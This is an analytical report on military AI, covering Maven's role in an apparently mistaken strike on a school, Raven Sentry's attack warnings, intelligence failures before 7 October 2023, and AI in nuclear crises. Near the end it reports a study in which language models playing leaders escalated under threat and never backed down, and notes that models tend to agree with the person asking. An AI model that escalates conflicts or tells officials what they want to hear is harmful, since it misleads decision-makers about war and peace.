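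Some headlines went further than Bloomberg's findings. Erfan's title blames AI alone, and the title of a French article, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, names Palantir's software as the origin of the strike. Both articles then describe AI as one of several factors. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

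It is not publicly known what the heavy reliance on AI consisted of. Staff may have assumed that the Maven Smart System (MSS) had verified the records it displayed, which would be a form of automation bias. Even if MSS recommended the site, it may only have repeated the DIA's code, which was wrong before any software ranked the target. The accounts from March and September can therefore both be right. People failed to correct the entry, and software may then have moved it towards a strike faster and made it look more reliable than it was.

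Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI can speed up this kind of error if it simply copies what the military already does.

The US military made a similar mistake in 1999, without modern AI. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

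The evidence is much stronger for some parts of the Minab account than for others:

| Claim | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base by 2016 | Satellite images |
| The United States carried out the strike | Verified video of a Tomahawk, and Cooper's testimony |
| The target entry was out of date | Unnamed officials in several news reports |
| An analyst had identified the school | An unnamed official, with similar accounts from CNN and Bloomberg |
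| Commanders bypassed warnings | Three unnamed sources, two of whom gave speed as the reason |
| Staff relied too heavily on AI | Unnamed officials familiar with the inquiry |

The entry was almost certainly outdated. Several news organisations reported this from their own sources, and it would explain why US forces aimed at a building that had visibly changed. The claims about commanders' motives are weaker, because Cohen's sources also criticise Central Command for its secrecy and may be inclined to blame its leaders.

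### What could have prevented it

Four changes might have prevented the strike: a better detector, a current record, a database linked to the tool that held the analyst's finding, and a slower review. The table shows the probable effect of each change on each failure. "Harmless" means the failure could still have happened, but the target entry would have been correct.

| Failure | Better detector | Current record | Linked database | Slower review |
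|---|---|---|---|---|
| The entry marked the building as military | Not prevented | Prevented | Probably prevented | Possibly prevented |
| The analyst's finding did not reach target developers | Not prevented | Harmless | Prevented | Possibly prevented |
| Nobody caught the error by checking recent images | Possibly prevented | Harmless | Not prevented | Probably prevented |
| Commanders bypassed the warnings | Not prevented | Harmless | Not prevented | Probably prevented |

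A more accurate detector would have made little difference. It might have marked the building correctly, but it would not have shown who used the building. Nor was this domain shift, because the military's mistake did not depend on a model misreading an unfamiliar scene.

Software that compares images taken at different times might have flagged the fence and the new entrances. But according to Albergotti, reviewers normally request this comparison only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it in this case. If a site looks normal in an old record, reviewers may therefore never request the comparison that would show it has changed.

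Running the comparison on every target would solve that problem but would also produce many alerts. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sites have visibly changed since analysts last recorded them, and 20 of the 400 have gone from military to civilian use. Even if the software detected changes without error, only one alert in 20 would reveal a civilian site, and staff would need time to go through the rest.

An up-to-date record would have been the school's surest protection. Military experts told Albergotti that Central Command would have taken the site off its list if the entry had identified it as a school. The share of wrong entries depends largely on how often staff check them. If 2 percent of sites change function each year, about 18 percent of entries will be wrong after ten years without a check, but no more than about 4 percent will be wrong at any time if staff check every site every two years.

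Such checks need not take much staff time. Checking half of a list of 5,000 sites each year, at 30 minutes per site, would take 1,250 hours, which is less than one person's working year. Difficult sites would take much longer, and the command would also have to correct any errors it found.

Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would have put the two conflicting descriptions of the building side by side, but this would have helped only if staff had been required to resolve the conflict before a strike. The official who spoke to the AP described a failure to share information among agencies and staffs, which linking two programs might not fix. Software could also compare targets with the no-strike list by location, but it would miss any school not on the list.

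More review time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look for new evidence. Albergotti points out that they had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite images with older ones.

Commanders could have postponed targets with old records and struck the others first. The buildings at Minab could not move, although personnel and equipment could have left the base once the war began. In hindsight, a delay of a few days looks small in a war that has lasted nine months. By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Even a one-day delay would probably have saved the children, because Iran had closed its schools by the next day. However, the same error in another record could still have killed people elsewhere.

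### Central Command's changes

Since the strike, Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to change MSS, which can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use, according to The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg. The command also strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

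The new checks use AI to counter over-reliance on AI, by giving analysts reasons to question a target. The danger is that staff will treat a target as verified because the software has not flagged it.

The changes should make people more likely to notice a record like the one for Minab. They may do less to stop commanders from ignoring warnings, since alerts already existed in February. A flag would have more effect if it blocked a strike until an analyst resolved it, or if an officer had to record a reason for overriding it. Central Command has not said publicly whether it requires either. MSS cannot correct the main intelligence databases, so someone still has to fix the original entry.

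Central Command has not published how many wrong entries the new checks have found or missed. It could test the checks on sites whose current use it already knows, including some that have changed from military to civilian. Lewis told O'Connor that a military that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. In July, Cohen reported that Central Command had restricted the inquiry's interviews to a few officers, although the information could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran.

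## Do these systems reduce ambiguity in practice?

In Minab, neither the software nor the staff resolved a doubt that an analyst had reportedly settled years earlier. Maven's supporters can point to other cases in which it showed people something they had missed, or showed it to them sooner. The best of these cases concern whether anything is there at all. The evidence is weaker on what an object is and whether a record is current, and weakest on what an adversary intends. Most published results measure the systems' speed or output, and few measure how often they are right.

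### People whom analysts missed

Maven detected the shepherd in less than a second, whereas an analyst had needed 40 seconds, but this result measures only speed on one video. *Point, click, destroy* doesn't give the number of false detections on the same footage, and at one stage in Afghanistan Maven labelled trees as people. If it had marked five trees as well as the shepherd, the analyst would still have needed time to pick him out. Maven also detected only a person, and someone still had to recognise that he was a shepherd and not a fighter. A fair test would compare analysts' delays and false alarms on a few hundred clips, with and without the software's help.

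Kraus's example of the person in the bushes is better evidence that Maven can reduce doubt about whether someone is there, because the software correctly detected someone the human screeners had missed during a live raid. But most of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage, and nobody can count the hidden people whom both the software and the screeners missed.

The raid also suggests that people and software miss different things, so they could be more useful together than either is alone. Suppose Bloomberg's 2024 figures for tanks, 84 percent for people and 60 percent for Maven, are both recall. If their misses are unrelated, the two together would find about 94 percent of the tanks. If the software finds only tanks that people also find, the combined figure would stay at 84 percent. The true figure is probably somewhere between these, but the raid's one example, the person in the bushes,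 is too little evidence to estimate it.

### Twenty people and an inflatable tank

Probasco's comparison of the 20-person cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises with the 2003 Iraq cell, which had more than 2,000 staff, somewhat overstates the newer cell's advantage. The Iraq figure includes support staff, while the Scarlet Dragon figure leaves out the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped develop the software. The Iraq cell also worked in a real war, whereas the corps fired at practice targets. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting.

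Later writers have overstated the result. Kahn and colleagues, citing Probasco, write that the corps cut the time needed "to accurately target" by a factor of 100. But the hundredfold difference in Probasco's comparison is in staff, not time, and the comparison did not measure accuracy.

The time needed to pass along a target fell sharply in the exercises. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the first target took 743 minutes, and staff later needed less than one minute. The target was an inflatable tank in the open. A detector that labels an inflatable tank as a tank passes this test, but in a war it would have mistaken a decoy for a real tank. The test therefore shows that the links between sensor and weapon worked, but not how accurately the software could identify objects.

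More recent exercises have also focused on those links. In Scarlet Dragon 26-1, according to the U.S. Department of War, a rocket-artillery unit practised loading a launcher onto a transport aircraft and unloading it while receiving targeting data through the Maven Smart System (MSS). A unit that can do this is ready to fire sooner after landing, whether or not the data are correct.

*From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, says that "better" is harder to measure than "faster". It adds that a language model's analysis is harder to check than a vehicle classifier's reports, which operators can at least in principle verify. Exercise organisers are well placed to make such checks because they know what every target is. They could publish how many decoys and civilian vehicles the cell chose to strike.

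### Points of interest for Ukraine

Maven's support for Ukraine is the largest favourable case. Kraus reports that by May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. They often included a time stamp, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. According to The Spectator, Ukraine destroyed one Russian missile launcher 18 minutes after it was spotted.

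The figure of 267 measures volume. There appears to be no public count of how many points were real military targets, how many Ukraine struck, or how many its own drones had already found. The share of false points could therefore be higher on busier days. For example, if 95 percent of the points were real on a day with 70, but only 75 percent on a day with 267, Ukraine would receive about three times as many real targets on the busier day (200 instead of 67) and almost 20 times as many false ones (67 instead of three or four).

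Some of the points were useful, since Ukraine kept acting on them and the corps kept improving the software. But the New York Times described the results as mixed in April 2024, according to *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024). Ukraine's version of Maven also lacked the most sensitive American intelligence, so its results may differ from the American version's.

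In a Carnegie podcast, Jon Bateman asked Katrina Manson whether AI had made a tangible difference on the battlefield, for instance by keeping Ukraine in the fight longer. Manson distinguished tactics from strategy. Software can help an army strike more targets, but Russia went wrong in 2022 because it misjudged Ukraine's will to fight, and a longer list of targets would not have corrected that.

| Case | What it measures | Missing comparison |
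|---|---|---|
| The shepherd | Speed, on one video | False detections on the same video, and results on others |
| The person in the bushes | Correctness, for one detection | Hidden people whom the software missed |
| Scarlet Dragon | Speed and staffing | Errors with and without the software |
| Ukraine | Volume, up to 267 points in a day | The share that were real, and the share Ukraine already knew about |

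### How old the picture is

When MSS shortens the time between a detection and a decision, it reduces doubt about whether a moving target is still where it was detected. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be less than 700 metres away after one minute, 12 kilometres away after 18 minutes, and almost 500 kilometres away after 743 minutes. Reducing this doubt is probably the clearest benefit of the time savings in Scarlet Dragon.

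Fixed sites are different, because a building's use can change while its location stays the same. Sending an old record to a commander faster doesn't make it more current, as the Minab strike showed. Software can help by combining records that different units hold. In Afghanistan, according to Kraus, an earlier Palantir platform revealed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times. US forces learned something new, but this came from joining databases and needed no image recognition. The records also covered their own actions at the site, so they would have had to observe it again to learn who was currently using it.

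Maven can also supply current information that isn't in any database. *Point, click, destroy* reports that it estimated how many people were crowding the airfield during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The review does not compare these estimates with a manual count.

### Does speed cost rigour?

CSIS writes that MSS can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this claim on a software feature that lets people review the labels AI assigns. As evidence of performance, it cites the staffing comparison from Scarlet Dragon and a tenfold increase in the number of targets the United States could strike in a day, but it gives no error rate with either figure.

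The statement could still be true if the software mainly saves clerical work. Cukor estimated that 97% of the time on a task goes to gathering data and 3% to analysing it. If software cut the gathering in a 100-minute task from 97 minutes to seven, the task would take ten minutes and analysts would still have three minutes to analyse the data.

That margin disappears at higher speeds. The tenfold gain that an NGA official credits to computer vision, combined with a further fivefold gain from language models, would cut the task to two minutes, less than the three previously spent on analysis alone. Analysts would then have to spend less time thinking or leave some of the analysis to the software, in which case its mistakes would matter more. These are rough estimates from people who favour the programme, but they suggest that CSIS's statement may hold for a moderate increase in speed but not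 for a large one.

In a direct test, two groups of analysts would review the same possible targets, and only one group would use MSS. The testers would know which targets were valid and would compare how many wrong ones each group approved at different speeds. No such comparison appears to be public.

### Raven Sentry

Maven's detectors identify what is visible, while Raven Sentry, an American and NATO project in Afghanistan, was meant to predict what an enemy would do next. The main account of the project is Spahr's *Raven Sentry* (2024). Spahr, an Army colonel, was chief of staff of the intelligence directorate at NATO headquarters in Kabul from July 2019 to July 2020.

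NATO was withdrawing troops, aircraft and analysts, and wanted warning of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. The team trained a model on three databases of past attacks, then used it to monitor 17 commercial sources of geospatial data, along with news and social media. Because the system used only unclassified data, engineers without security clearances could work on it and the team could share its findings with Afghan forces.

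The model looked for unusual activity, such as movement along routes that insurgents had used before or a gathering of officials that might be a target. It adjusted the risk for conditions that had favoured past attacks: a temperature above about 4°C, a moon less than 30 percent lit, and no rain. Reaching the warning threshold usually took several anomalies. Each warning named a government centre and a period of higher risk, and marked the one-kilometre grid squares where the sensors had recorded unusual activity. One warning predicted an attack on the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July.

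In October 2020 the analysts, who were part of the team that built and ran Raven Sentry, judged that it had reached about 70 percent accuracy. Spahr does not define what they counted as correct. In testing, the model responded to more than 41 attacks in five historically violent provinces, in most cases with over 48 hours' warning. Spahr does not report how many attacks it missed or how many warnings were not followed by an attack. The team tuned it like a cancer screening test, accepting false alarms so as to miss fewer attacks.

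A figure of 70 percent could be impressive or worthless, depending on how common attacks were. Suppose insurgents attacked a centre at random, on average once every ten days. Someone who predicted an attack in every 12-day period, without looking at any data, would be right about 70 percent of the time. If attacks came once every 60 days, the same guess would be right only 18 percent of the time, and a score of 70 percent would show skill. The team needed to compare the model with a simple rule like this, especially because it tested the model in violent provinces.

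Successful warnings also make accuracy harder to measure. If Afghan forces reinforced a town after a warning and the insurgents called off their attack, the warning would look false. The team could have estimated how often this happened by withholding some warnings at random, but no commander would agree to that when lives were at risk.

Raven Sentry's problem was a favourable one because insurgents often repeated themselves. Some attacks took place at the same site, at the same time of year and with the same weapons as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s. The analysts also used the system carefully, treating each warning as a reason to look at a place and comparing it with other intelligence before anyone acted.

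The model ran full-time from October 2020, after Spahr had left Kabul, until the war ended in August 2021. Its shutdown is therefore not evidence that it failed, but ten months gave the team little time to measure its success. It was also a tactical tool that predicted attacks on individual centres, while the larger question by 2021 was whether the Afghan government would survive.

### Cheaper prediction and human judgement

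Raven Sentry fits an argument about where AI helps in war, made by the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as a vehicle's type or the location of the next attack. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, including which risks are worth taking.

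Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When one good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that cheaper prediction raises the value of good data and of human judgement. They expect the benefit to vary with the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as with targeting errors |
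| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Estimating an adversary's intent is a prediction in these terms, but usually one with sparse data. Deciding how to act on the estimate requires judgement. Suppose a model estimates a 3 percent chance of an attack on a border. If reinforcing the border costs one unit and would prevent a loss of 100 units in an attack, reinforcement is worthwhile at any chance above 1 percent. If leaders think it would prevent a loss of only 20 units, it is worthwhile only above 5 percent. The prediction is the same in both cases, and leaders would still have to judge which loss to assume even if the model were more accurate.

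Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect that if AI becomes good at solving one problem, a capable enemy will try to change the problem or attack the people whose judgement guides the machines. They developed the argument further in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), where they warn that good data and clear judgement may be missing in war.

One objection is that people may stop exercising the judgement that has become so valuable. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI pushes sensing, targeting and parts of judgement deeper into the system. In theory this frees people to make higher-level choices, but they may hand over those choices too. This makes Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion less reassuring but doesn't refute it, because people can exercise less judgement even as the need for it grows.

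Some officers expect machines to take over more of the work than Goldfarb and Lindsay do. General Chris Donahue, who led the corps's support for Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Goldfarb and Lindsay allow for automation where people can specify their judgement in advance. Naval planners are considering a version of this for a war in the Pacific. If they declared an area of sea a war zone and gave civilian ships time to leave, they might let weapons attack any vessel inside it. They would make one difficult judgement at the start, which would be wrong about any fishing boats that stayed.

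Armed forces may also reorganise to suit AI. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, expects those that adopt it to develop more formal procedures and to use it mostly in settings that are already well ordered. He warns that this could create unmanageable administrative complexity.

Language models present a newer challenge to the argument, which predates their wide use. Maven's former technology chief at the geospatial agency says they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. They can suggest explanations that staff have not considered, but no public test appears to have compared their estimates of intent with what an adversary later did.

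### The attack of 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked southern Israel from Gaza, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. Israel monitored Gaza with cameras, sensors and intercepted communications, and it had advance information about much of the attack. *Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago* (Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman, New York Times, 2023) reports that Israeli officials had obtained a document of about 40 pages, which they code-named Jericho Wall. It described rocket fire, drones to disable the border's cameras and automated guns, and gunmen crossing on paragliders, on motorcycles and on foot.

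In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had held an exercise that closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza praised the analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The Israeli military's inquiry, published in February 2025, blamed a long-standing belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

Israel had little doubt that the Hamas fighters were there or who they were, and it had a copy of their plan. Officials misread the intent, taking the plan for an ambition that Hamas could not yet carry out. More cameras or a better detector would have given them more evidence of exercises they already knew about.

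A model that learns from past events could easily have made the same mistake. Suppose Hamas had held 30 exercises and none had led to an invasion. A common statistical rule adds two imagined exercises to the record, one that led to an invasion and one that didn't, which makes the estimated chance of an invasion after the next exercise one in 32, or about 3 percent. That would have supported the colonel's view that an attack was unlikely. But losing 1,200 people is so much worse than reinforcing a border unnecessarily that even a 3 percent chance could have justified reinforcing it. The failure was therefore partly one of judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense.

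The case is also a reason to be cautious about relying on human judgement. People made the decisive error, and a colonel dismissed a veteran analyst's correct warning. A system that repeatedly flagged evidence against the accepted view might have helped the analyst, but one trained on the unit's past reports might have repeated that view and made it seem more authoritative.

The United States could face a similar problem over Taiwan. Manson notes that a Chinese exercise around the island might one day be cover for an invasion, and that it would be very hard to tell the difference. She thinks AI could help by finding patterns that predict an invasion.

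Analysts might, for example, look for stocks of blood or fuel that an exercise would not need. But China could build up such stocks for every exercise, or hide them.

### Advice from a machine in a crisis

A correct warning helps only if leaders heed it. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. When a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, they also thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if only human operators were involved.

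The reluctance to act on AI analysis could prevent a war that starts with a false alarm, or it could leave a country unprepared for a real attack. The experiments measured willingness to act, not whether acting was right. The crises were also hypothetical, and the respondents' attitudes may have changed since, because most of them could not have had much experience of language models at the time.

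The Carnegie Endowment (2024) used an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan to explore how an AI adviser might affect decisions in the US National Security Council. It suggested the effects could be greater if American leaders knew their adversaries had similar technology. The leaders would then have to guess both what the other side intended and what its software was advising.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the opposing leaders. Their reasoning was sophisticated, but threats more often led to counter-escalation than to compliance. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, although some reduced the level of violence.

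A model with these tendencies could mislead an analyst who asked it what a human leader would do, because human leaders sometimes back down. The study recommends checking such simulations against known patterns of human reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. Manson mentions another risk, that models tend to agree with the person asking. An official who asks whether an exercise is the start of an invasion may get a more alarming answer than one who asks whether it is routine.

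### Better sight and false warnings

Better intelligence could make war less likely by reducing misperception. Lindsay (2024) explains this in *The More Dismal Science* with a standard model of war as a failed bargain. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would inflict losses worth 10 on each. If both believe the first state has a 60 percent chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and its rival expects 30. Any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

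Now suppose the first state puts its chance of winning at 80 percent, while its rival still thinks the two are evenly matched. The first state expects 70 from a war and the rival expects 40. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. AI could prevent this war by giving both sides the same accurate picture, or cause it by giving one side a secret advantage or false confidence. Lindsay stresses that many military uses of AI depend on secrecy, and concludes that the overall effect on war is indeterminate.

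Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, likewise think that such tools could be stabilising if they give leaders better insight into an adversary's operations. They worry mainly that leaders would have too little data to know how far to trust a warning. A system that has run for 1,000 days of peace without a false alarm could still average about one a year, and nobody will have learned from those days whether it would recognise an attack. Yet a long quiet period could persuade leaders that the system works.

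They also draw on VRYAN, a Soviet programme of the 1980s that collected signs of a Western nuclear attack and used a computer to assess them. Officers ordered to look for signs of an attack will report such signs, and their reports then reinforce the fear behind the orders. An AI system trained on these reports would have the same bias.

In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) fears that a future officer might trust the machine, or that a confident government might remove the officer altogether. Developers would also have to train a missile-warning model mostly on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. However, a better system might not have raised the false alarm.

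Faster analysis can also help or harm. If software assesses a warning in two minutes instead of ten, leaders gain eight minutes to check it before missiles arrive. They lose that benefit if they retaliate sooner instead. Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident they could strike back after an attack, because they can wait. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to act on a doubtful warning.

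Horowitz argues that both the hopeful and the fearful view may be right at different times. People tend to overrate a new technology at first and stop looking for its errors. Later, after well-known failures, they may distrust systems that have become reliable. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs crisis wargames at the Hoover Institution, shares the concern about overconfidence and thinks it could raise tensions. Horowitz suggests that rivals share information about accidents with military AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about incidents between their ships.

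He acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the question, because governments have only begun to use AI in nuclear systems. Wargames help, but the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls them insufficient, since no simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. The research also comes from a small group. Horowitz co-authored the 2019 paper, the survey of security experts and both aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.
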